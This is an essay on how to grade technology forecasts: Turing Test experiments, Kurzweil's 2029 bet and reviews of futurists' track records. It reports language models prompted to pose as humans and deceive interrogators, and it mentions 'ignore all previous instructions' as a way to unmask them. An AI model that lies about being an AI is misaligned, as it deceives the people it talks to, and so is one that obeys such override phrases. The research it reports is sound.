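Critics also complained that the character was a foreign child, whom a judge may forgive for odd English and gaps in knowledge that would expose a machine posing as an adult. This objection is weaker than the one about the size of the trial, because Turing said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks". Proudfoot thinks that these would include pretending to be a foreigner, although she too denies that Goostman passed.

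The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also rejected the claim, even though he had bet $20,000 in 2002 that a computer would pass a Turing Test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found Goostman lacking, posted a transcript to show why, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

### Six conditions and two pass marks

Jones and Bergen provide much better evidence in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose results were first released in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, the interrogator used a split screen to message a person and an AI system at the same time, knowing that exactly one of them was human. Games lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis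 covered 1,023 games.

Jones and Bergen gave the language models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing Test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included some useful background, such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

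For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, and GPT-4o with the basic prompt. ELIZA helped check whether a machine scored 50% because it was convincing or because the interrogators were guessing, since interrogators who guessed would also choose ELIZA as the human half the time.

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI system for the human.

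| Condition | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | All games | At least 30%? | Indistinguishable in both groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | Yes | No |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | No | No |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | No | No |

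Four of the six conditions reach Turing's 30% threshold over all games. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, indistinguishability, which a machine meets if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at picking out the real person. Only the two persona conditions meet it in both groups. So whether the models pass with the basic prompt in these games depends on which standard the grader applies.

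The choice of interrogators matters just as much. Only the two persona conditions reach 30% with the undergraduates, while all four conditions with the newer models reach it with the Prolific workers, and none of those is significantly below chance. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates were better at identifying the models because they could ask about things like lunch spots on campus. We therefore have to define Turing's "average interrogator" before we can grade the basic prompts. The persona conditions can be graded without that definition because they reach 30% with both groups.

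The indistinguishability criterion is easier to pass in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 32 of its 76 games (42%) against Prolific workers, which is not significantly different from chance. The same 42% over several hundred games would count as a failure. GPT-4.5 with the persona didn't need a small sample to pass, because interrogators in both groups chose it over the real person significantly more than half the time.

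One could object that a machine that wins 73% of its games is also distinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen reply that some people seem more human to a stranger than others do, so one person could beat another just as consistently. They argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does.

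The same account explains why ELIZA did so well. It scored 27% among Prolific workers, three points short of Turing's 30%, which makes that threshold look low for a machine. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was too rude or sarcastic to match their idea of an AI system. An interrogator in 2000, who had never used a polite chatbot, would not have had that idea, so the test's difficulty depends on who takes part.

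Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with a fixed limit of fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. In 396 games with Prolific workers, GPT-5 with the persona won 59%, LLaMa with the persona 56% and ELIZA 17%. Fifteen minutes is long enough on either reading of Turing's "five minutes of questioning", which might mean five minutes with the machine alone or five minutes divided between two witnesses, as in the original games. But Jones and Bergen did not repeat the test with undergraduates, who had been harder to fool.

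The interrogators mostly made small talk. Only 12% of games included the sort of question about knowledge or reasoning that Turing imagined, and Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". This bears on whether a machine that passes is intelligent, but it doesn't affect the grade for Turing's forecast, which was only about how often interrogators would be right.

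### An experiment without a time limit

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), including Proudfoot, call the claims that language models have passed premature. They ran 37 games in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, using the older model GPT-4-Turbo. Interrogators could take as long as they liked, and the games lasted 14 minutes on average. They identified the machine correctly in 36 of the 37 games, so it fooled only 3% of them, far below Turing's threshold.

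Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, so we can apply Copeland's scoring rule. Interrogators were right in 16 of them (43%), which is not statistically different from guessing. To do as well as the men, a machine would have to fool interrogators about 57% of the time. In practice, this rule and the comparison with chance set nearly the same pass mark. With the persona, GPT-4.5 is well above 57% and LLaMa is almost exactly at it, although a figure from 37 games in another country is only a rough guide.

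Temtsin and colleagues suggest that time limits may explain why machines passed earlier tests but not theirs. Their data give this little support, because they found no significant link between the length of a game and the interrogator's accuracy. But this was a weak test, since only one interrogator in the computer games made a mistake. The fifteen-minute games are better evidence against it, because both persona models still passed. LLaMa's score with Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, but a drop that small could be chance. A limit of an hour or more might still make a difference.

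The model and the prompt seem more likely explanations. Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party experiments in which interrogators spotted older language models more than 90% of the time, much as they did in New Zealand. Temtsin and colleagues also told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally and keep its answers to two sentences, almost the opposite of the slangy persona. The model also had to pass as a student at the interrogators' own university, so they could easily test its local knowledge.

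The experiment by Temtsin and colleagues shows that GPT-4-Turbo, with that prompt, imitated a human poorly. This can't refute a forecast that some program would succeed. They think their result may extend to other language models because progress has become incremental, but the scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 make that hard to believe.

### How late was Turing?

Turing's forecast has come true, about 25 years late. Jones and Bergen reported their results in 2025, but LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models they tested, came out in July 2024, so the milestone was within reach by 2024 at the latest. An experiment like theirs can't show when a model first became able to pass.

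The prediction clearly failed at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fairly obvious questions exposed every program that entered the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing Test contest, in the years before 2000.

If we read "about fifty years" as the year 2000, Turing's forecast has a ranked score of about 25 years, not much better than the 30 years for Simon and Newell's chess prediction. The error is much smaller as a ratio, because Turing's milestone took about one and a half times as long as he expected (75 years instead of 50), while chess took four times as long as predicted. His companion forecast, about how people would come to use the word "thinking", needs a different kind of evidence.

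The 1952 estimate now looks too cautious. Jones and Bergen let interrogators ask anything, and machines stood a very good chance of passing as human, at least 27 years earlier than Turing thought possible. Someone who thinks "no questions barred" also rules out a time limit can still consider the estimate unsettled, since nobody has yet published an untimed test of a recent model with a good persona. If we accept the timed tests, Turing's 1950 prediction was too early by about as many years as his 1952 estimate was too late.

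### The bet for 2029

Kurzweil made his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and its test is far more demanding than five minutes of chat. Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. Kurzweil and Kapor each appoint one member of a committee, and these two appoint a third. The committee chooses three human judges and three human "foils", who compete with one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial.

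Kurzweil wins if a computer meets two conditions before the end of 2029. It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the foils.

Even a perfect imitation could fail under these rules. Suppose the judges can't tell the candidates apart at all, so that each ranks them at random and calls the lowest one the machine. The computer's median rank is then 3 or 4 half the time, and in those cases it always equals or beats at least two foils. Its median rank is 2 with a probability of 22/64, and it then passes only 2 times in 11. With a median rank of 1 it always fails. Its chance of passing a trial is therefore

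1/2 + (22/64 × 2/11) = 9/16, or about 56%.

Each test session includes at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. With three independent trials, a perfect imitation would succeed 92% of the time if it needed one pass, 59% if it needed two, and 18% if it needed all three. The committee will write the detailed procedures, and the number of passes it requires could decide the bet.

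In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) each explained why they expected to win. Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies and emotions, and never write down most of what they learn this way. A computer that had read every book would still lack that knowledge, so a smart judge could expose the machine by asking about ordinary human experience. He also pointed to AI's history of over-optimism, such as the 1980s investment boom in expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists.

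Kurzweil based his prediction on trends in hardware and brain science. He expected conventional chips to match the brain's processing capacity before 2020. He also expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out how its regions operate, and copy their methods in software. The resulting machine could then teach itself by reading. He believed that no set of simpler tricks would get a machine through a properly designed test, so any machine that passed would have human-level intelligence.

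Neither argument has held up entirely. Today's language models learned from enormous amounts of text, as Kurzweil expected, but nobody built them by copying the brain region by region. Kapor's argument has held up less well so far. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to spot the machine, probably because people have written so much about things like love and weather. Saying something bizarre worked better, as did telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. But a two-hour interview gives a judge much more time to find a contradiction, and Kapor may yet be right about interviews of that length.

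Only a session held under the bet's own rules can decide it, so none of the published experiments counts. The bet's page still listed no winner in April 2026. Kurzweil or a committee member can call a session before 2029 by paying for it or raising the money. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, does not have to hold more than two of these early sessions.

### Why forecasters give different odds

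In July 2025, the Manifold prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. In October, 525 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that an AI would pass the bet's test before 2030 at 85%, in response to a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

Part of the difference may come from the dates and from the people who took part. But the Manifold market also has a narrower criterion, since it resolves as yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won. Someone could be sure that machines will be good enough by 2029 and still doubt that three judges will each sit through eight hours of interviews, that the committee will agree on procedures, or that a good imitation will be lucky in the rankings. A price of 60% is therefore compatible with a much higher probability that machines will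 be good enough.

A third forecast concerns a similar test with no bet attached. In October 2025, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029. If that is the median, it implies a chance only somewhat above 50% that an AI will pass by the end of 2029, well below the 85% that the same site gave for the bet. The two questions describe different tests and had different numbers of forecasters, so the estimates needn't agree exactly, but a gap that large suggests that forecasters were imagining quite different judges. All these figures are more than a year old and predate the publication of the fifteen-minute results in May 2026.

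### A model that won't pose as human

A computer could also fail the bet's test by being honest. Jones and Bergen note that a language model without any prompt would fail a Turing Test for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI system. In 19% of their games, the interrogator asked directly whether the witness was human. A judge with two hours would surely ask this, and a computer that answered truthfully would fail.

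Kurzweil wrote in 2002 that a machine could not be honest about its origins and still pass. He said it would need to invent a human life story, which he thought made its task harder than that of the human foils. The bet's rules therefore let all the candidates use fictional histories. The bet thus tests both whether a machine can converse and whether it will deceive, and a developer can train a model to refuse to deceive without making it worse at conversation. When choosing a model, Temtsin and colleagues asked each one whether it was a bot and ruled out any that said yes.

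This problem probably won't decide the bet, because Kurzweil's side can choose the computer and needs only one capable model that will pretend to be human. A prompt was enough to get GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B to do this, and Jones and Bergen point out that developers could train the same behaviour into a model directly. But the strongest models of 2029 might all refuse, and Kurzweil's side would then have to use a weaker one, which two hours of questioning might expose even if the best model would have passed.

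Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change the rules of their bet if the rules prove inconsistent with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. One could argue that failing a machine for refusing to lie is inconsistent with that aim, but Kapor would have little reason to agree to a change. The bet has no escape clause like the one in Simon and Newell's chess prediction, so Kurzweil would lose if every strong model refused to lie, even if judges could not tell those models from people in any other way.

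## Why do graders disagree about Ray Kurzweil's record?

Ray Kurzweil, who has bet that a computer will pass a Turing Test by 2029, made many more dated predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, often in the present tense. The book has become a standard test case, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses it as one of five examples. Several people have graded the predictions for 2009, with scores ranging from 30% to 94% right. They all graded the same chapter, so most of the difference must come from the graders and their methods.

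### The grades

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He called 115 "entirely correct". He called another 12 "essentially correct", mostly because he expected these to come true within a few years. That makes 127, or 86%. He called 17 partially correct and three wrong. According to *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critical article in IEEE Spectrum by the science journalist John Rennie, Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 predictions and graded 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total.

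For an independent check, Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the same chapter into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to grade each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, of which 42% were true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group graded the list on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. Their grades were harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

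In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, this time split into 105 statements. Of the 46 volunteers, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results on the same five-point scale: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

The lowest figure, 7%, comes from the engineer Dan Luu, who graded Kurzweil in 2022 as part of a wider study of futurists. Luu read each prediction as written, required every part of it to be true, and counted a near miss as a miss. He left out predictions that he found too vague to grade or didn't think worth looking up, and judged four of the remaining 59 correct. Adding three borderline cases he had excluded, and counting them as correct, would raise the score to 7 of 62, or 11%.

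| Grader | Predictions | Right, including weaker grades | Wrong, including weaker grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier tally | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, full review | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59, for various dates up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

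Luu's 7% and Kurzweil's 86% are scores for different sets of predictions. Luu used a Wikipedia list that an associate of Kurzweil's had cited in support of the 86%. The list includes predictions for 2019, which other graders also scored lower, and some from a 1990 book. It also summarizes the predictions in shorter, blunter terms than Kurzweil used.

The 86% and the 42% describe the same chapter, so we can estimate how much of the gap splitting and lateness could explain. If Armstrong's list only cuts Kurzweil's 147 predictions into smaller pieces, and all 25 extra pieces are false, Kurzweil's score falls to 127/172, or 74%. If we also stop counting the 12 late, "essentially correct" predictions as correct, it falls to 115/172, or 67%, which is still 25 points above the volunteers' figure. The two lists probably don't match up this neatly, but splitting and lateness together seem to explain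 less than half of the gap. The rest comes from how people read the words and what they believed about the world in 2009.

### One prediction or six?

Kurzweil predicted for 2009 that "cables are disappearing" and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers "and the occasional keyboard" would communicate by short-distance wireless. He marked this prediction correct. Armstrong, who was in an office full of cables, called it weakly true. Luu marked Wikipedia's version of the prediction wrong and thought it would still be wrong in 2022.

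The prediction has at least six parts, and the table shows a grade for each on a loose and a strict reading. A part is true on the loose reading if wireless versions were in common use by 2009, and on the strict reading only if wireless was the usual arrangement by then.

| Part | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | True | False |
| Pointing devices | True | False |
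| Microphones | True | Disputed |
| Displays | False | False |
| Printers | True | False |
| Keyboards | True | False |

Graders dispute the prediction about microphones because they could not agree on whether to count Bluetooth phone headsets, or the microphones built into phones and laptops.

On the loose reading, a grader who scores each part of Kurzweil's prediction separately gives him five out of six, or 83%, while a grader who treats it as a single claim has to mark it false because it was wrong about displays. On the strict reading, he scores at most one in six, however the grader splits the prediction. Splitting therefore matters much more for a prediction that is mostly right than for one that is mostly wrong.

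Either method is defensible, but neither supports Kurzweil's grade of "correct", because his discussion gives no example of a wireless display. He had a grade for partially correct predictions and should have used it here.

Armstrong's first attempt at grading Kurzweil, before he recruited the volunteers, shows the same effect on a larger scale. He picked ten of the chapter's 63 paragraphs at random and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. A reader who regraded the same ten paragraphs accepted only two. The reader attributed most of the difference to Armstrong's willingness to call a paragraph weakly true when most of it was solid, and thought Kurzweil would score higher if each sentence were graded separately. This surprised Armstrong, who had thought he was being too strict.

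Splitting predictions can also lower a forecaster's score. All 34 graders of the 2019 predictions agreed on only five statements, which they marked false. These concerned three-dimensional phone calls, being fooled about whether someone is physically present, a convincing artificial sense of touch, and the use of such technology for medical examinations and sex. Nearly all of this depends on virtual reality being good enough to pass for the real thing, so Kurzweil's one large mistake about virtual reality counted as five false predictions.

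In other cases, judging each statement separately gives credit too easily. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The methods post for *Assessing Kurzweil* required each statement to be judged on its own, so one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. This gives Kurzweil half marks for a passage whose only interesting claim was wrong. A better rule might be to split a passage only where one part could come true without the other and somebody might have doubted both. Applying that rule takes judgement too, but it would fix the problem for the statements about roads and most of those about virtual reality.

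### How late is wrong?

Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations a second. IBM was then building a machine of that speed, called Sequoia, to start work in 2012. If we count 2012 as the arrival date, the machine came three years later than he predicted.

A grader who enforces the deadline counts this prediction for 2009 as a miss, because the milestone arrived in 2012. A grader who follows Armstrong also counts it as a miss, even though Armstrong gave the 2009 predictions until the end of 2011 because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format. Kurzweil describes it as off by a few years. A grader who scores the date itself can avoid this choice and record a ranked score of 3 years. Counting from 1999, the milestone took thirteen years instead of ten, so progress was about 77% as fast as predicted.

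One critic called the same prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". The critic was measuring the error in speed and Kurzweil was measuring it in time, and both measurements are right. Kurzweil notes that Sequoia would be nearly eight times as fast as the best machine in the world at the time of his review, so a year after the deadline the fastest computer ran at about an eighth of the speed he had predicted. But when performance doubles every year, making up an eightfold shortfall takes only three years.

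Kurzweil generally defends these predictions by saying that he dated them by decade, so a few years either way shouldn't matter. He applies the same argument to his Turing Test bet. If a computer passes in 2033, he says, he will have lost the money but his vision will have been "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by centuries. That would be a good reason to say that he came closer than they did, but not that his prediction was true.

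Graders can use their judgement about how much lateness to allow, as long as they decide beforehand and apply the same allowance to every prediction. Two years on a ten-year prediction seems fair for a forecaster who writes in round decades. But in 2010 Kurzweil gave full credit to predictions that had not yet come true, because he thought they were likely to within a year or two. This was a mistake, because a new forecast can't serve as evidence that an earlier one was right.

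The allowance also affects comparisons between Armstrong's two exercises, because he asked the graders of the 2019 predictions whether each was true in 2019, with no extra time. This change may explain part of the fall from 42% to 24%, but probably not much of it, since more than half of the assessments rated a prediction plainly false.

Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 actually describe 2019. If so, he may simply be ten years early on everything, or he may expect change to happen twice as fast as it does. His 1999 predictions for 2009 can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because both have them coming true in 2019. His 1999 predictions for 2019 can, because they would come true in 2029 under the first explanation and in 2039 under the second. Armstrong doubts that the pattern will be so regular. He also points out that most of the predictions, once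 true, will stay true, so the score should rise with time under almost any theory.

### What the words mean

Many of the predictions depend on words such as "most", "common" and "typically". Armstrong told his volunteers to interpret these words as a reader in 1999 would have, and to give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt. When Kurzweil grades his own predictions, he nearly always gives himself the benefit of the doubt. For example, he predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He rated this essentially correct by imagining someone at a desk and counting the phone, camera, headset and printer. He added that the newest devices contained two, four or eight computers each, because their processors had that many cores.

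The dispute over "typically" may never be settled, but a test that Rennie uses in IEEE Spectrum rules out some loose readings. A reading fails if it makes the prediction true on the day it was made, because that leaves nothing to predict. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, which was literally false. A looser reading is that small devices such as smartphones would do much of what computers do, but such devices were already on sale in 2005.

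The test also catches a prediction that Kurzweil graded as correct, "Most portable computers do not have keyboards". He defends the grade by counting music players, cameras and game players as portable computers. He also says that when he wrote the prediction, every portable computer had a keyboard. That is true only if "portable computer" means a laptop, because handheld game consoles and stylus-operated organisers were already common in the 1990s. Either meaning would be fair, but he mistakenly uses the narrow one for the 1990s and the broad one for 2009, which makes the change look much bigger than it was.

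Other disagreements are about facts. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits vertically, would be in common use by 2009, and he was wrong by any definition of "common". When a blogger challenged the prediction, he replied that many if not most semiconductors were already made that way. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey which projected that even by 2015 such chips would have about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. In his full review, Kurzweil limits the claim to chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, and cites a similar 6% forecast.

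Kurzweil also predicted that people would create most text by dictating to speech recognition software, "but keyboards are still used". He concedes that dictation did not produce most text in 2009. Only the part about keyboards had clearly come true, but he still calls the prediction partially correct.

### Should obvious predictions count?

Armstrong told his volunteers not to mark predictions down for being trivial, and the results reflect this. The prediction for 2019 they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Luu noticed that the few predictions he accepted were also the dull ones, such as that there would be no global economic collapse. He argued that Kurzweil shouldn't get credit for boldness when only his safe predictions come true. Rennie makes a related complaint about one of Kurzweil's best-known successes, his 1990 forecast that society would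 use computer networks for everyday tasks. By 1987 the French already had almost three million terminals for Minitel, a national service for looking up phone numbers, buying tickets and chatting to strangers.

This objection is easy to overdo, because events look more obvious once they have happened. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, two people argued at length over whether anyone in 1999 could have been confident that China's economy would keep growing. One thought the trend made it plain. The other replied that Japan's growth had looked just as dependable until it stopped, and asked whether the first would bet on the next ten years of Chinese growth. The first declined to bet on an exact rate.

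The best evidence of which predictions were obvious would be what people thought at the time. Another commenter, who had read the book in high school when it came out and marked in the margins which predictions seemed right, offered to look for the copy. Even one reader's marks from 1999 would be a better guide than any number of opinions from 2013. Without such a baseline, leaving obvious predictions in is the safer choice for measuring accuracy, but the resulting percentage is weak evidence of whether Kurzweil predicts the future better than other people.

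### Who does the grading?

Armstrong's volunteers and the Youtopia group had nearly the same instructions, but their scores differ by 12 points. This suggests that a change of graders alone can move a score by about ten points. The comparison is imperfect because the Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to grade, and Armstrong did not tell them to judge each statement separately from its neighbours.

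People who grade their own predictions seem to reach similar scores, which are much higher than those outside graders give. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, another professional futurist calls Kurzweil's review essentially sound. He reports that he graded his own forecasts from the 1990s as 66% correct and 22% essentially correct, for a total of 88%, almost the same as Kurzweil's.

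Kurzweil would say that outsiders don't know enough about technology to grade him. This is partly true. The reader who accepted only two of Armstrong's ten paragraphs almost rejected one of those two, but a news article Armstrong had linked showed that the systems described in the paragraph existed. Such ignorance usually counts against the forecaster, because people are more likely to be unaware of a product that exists than to believe in one that doesn't. Kurzweil knows the products very well, but he tends to treat a product's existence as proof that it is common.

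Another reader proposed a test for bias among the graders. Some would see Kurzweil's statements and others would see the same statements reversed, with "will be ubiquitous" changed to "will not be ubiquitous", and none would be told who wrote them. If the graders are unbiased, the shares who agree with the two versions should add up to no more than 100%. The reader expected a higher total, as happens in experiments with horoscopes. Armstrong's volunteers graded only the original statements and knew they were Kurzweil's.

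The same grades can give different results depending on how they are combined. The figure of 12% true for 2019 is the share of all individual assessments. Luu objected, correctly, that this isn't the share of predictions that are true, and averaged the grades for each prediction instead. Only 3 of the 105 predictions (3%) then round to "true". But averaging has its own bias, because it pulls every disputed prediction towards the middle of the scale. Only 32 predictions (30%) round to "false", compared with 52% of the individual assessments, so quoting the 3% without the 30% makes Kurzweil's record look worse than the data support.

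### Software and hardware

In 2020 a commenter revisiting *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote that Kurzweil's predictions about software seemed to have aged much better than those about hardware and biology, a difference that the percentages don't show. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps that people could use in ordinary conversation had arrived, mostly in the previous few years, but computer chips made of carbon nanotubes showed no sign of arriving. The commenter had only skimmed the list, and nobody seems to have counted how many predictions in each field came true. But the impression fits Kurzweil's account of his own method. He says he can predict the price and performance of computing but not which technical standard will win, and his nanotube prediction depended on a particular technology winning.

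The commenter was also impressed by the prediction that in 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use", which would have sounded eccentric in 1999. Neural networks were widely used by 2019, and the commenter was willing to overlook the genetic algorithms. Luu marked the prediction wrong because its wording required both to be in wide use.

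## Is the record of long-range futurists good or bad?

Dan Luu's harsh grading of Kurzweil was part of a wider dispute about whether anyone can usefully predict technology decades ahead. In June 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defended the practice in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply, which he takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, is to ask how good past thinkers were at predicting the future. Karnofsky found the record of three writers fairly encouraging, but in September Luu examined a different set of people and found their record dismal.

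### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted to test people who had thought a lot about technology but had not become famous for being right about it. He remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", looked it up, and found that it referred to Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He then commissioned a consultancy, Arb Research, to grade the predictions in their non-fiction. The study excluded their fiction because it had made them famous.

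Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions by pattern-matching and by hand. It dropped predictions unrelated to technology. Graders marked the rest as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also guessed how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time, on a scale from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky ignored the few predictions with horizons shorter than 30 years.

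| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Karnofsky uses the higher percentages. He was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would study documents and read books on the screens of their phones, though he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Clarke was solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein was poor. He wrote that the three together could be called mediocre but not clueless. Gavin Leech reached much the same verdict in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022).

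### Luu's futurists

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and examined eight whose predictions were old enough to check. He applied the strict rules he had used for Kurzweil, so near misses counted as misses, and he left out anything a futurist said only "may" happen. His summary, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum by Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, gives accuracy rates for only three of the eight. Kurzweil's was 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for the first part of a 1997 book, and the business author Patrick Dixon got 10%, or 8 of 79, for one chapter of a 1998 book. Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill made few predictions that Luu could judge, and he found none that came true. He thought John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler were mostly too vague to score.

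For contrast, Luu added some people whose predictions he remembered as good. He gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for predictions made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, but he usually waits for someone to make a rash claim and then bets against it. Luu could not give a numerical score to the memos that Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s, because they seldom gave dates, but he judged their general picture of the future very accurate. For instance, the executives foresaw that the web browser might become a more important platform than any operating system.

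Luu concluded that the accurate predictors, apart from Caplan, knew their subjects in depth and that they tended to study their own mistakes. Yegge complained that readers had graded him too generously, and the Microsoft memos criticise the company for failing to see that poor backwards compatibility would cause some of its products to fail. The futurists mostly applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew superficially. Dixon correctly predicted that software would always have bugs, but he reasoned that programmers would have to rewrite everything for each new generation of chips, and most bugs don't come from such rewrites. He also saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them.

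### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Both sides could also draw on an older evaluation. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each one independently on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for a baffling one, and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. A rating of 3 meant "not yet", so forecasts that were merely late generally failed.

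*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) found that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. The experts who judged them gave high marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and low marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The experts differed greatly over how many forecasts had come true, and they agreed least about loosely worded ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

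The confidence of the forecasts troubled Muehlhauser more than their hit rate. Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation was very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to happen, or only that they thought most of them fairly likely. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists "less likely" innovations, which it puts at even money "give or take a factor of five". That range goes up to five to one, or 83%, so every innovation on the first list should be likelier than that.

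If we take 90% as their probability for each forecast, their Brier score is about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by assigning 50% to every forecast. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but he distinguishes this from an inability to make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true. The distinction is sound, and a reader who knew about the overconfidence could have treated each forecast as roughly an even bet, but readers in 1967 had no way of knowing how much to discount the stated confidence.

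### Who gets into the sample?

Cowen had warned against picking thinkers who are famous because they got some big things right. Karnofsky thought he had avoided this by choosing novelists. A reader, Chris Lons, replied that science fiction writers may achieve classic status only if the futures they imagined still look plausible decades later, in which case the Big Three would be better forecasters than most of their peers. Another reader pointed out that Asimov was a well-known commentator on the future as well as a novelist.

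Luu's sample may be biased the other way, because people can become well-known futurists by making startling claims, which are less likely to come true. This might explain part of the gap between his scores and Arb's, which is too big to come only from near misses. Luu notes that even if near misses count as misses, the three novelists still do much better than his futurists. Scored that way, Heinlein, the worst of the three, gets 28%, and Dixon, the best of the futurists Luu could score, gets 10%.

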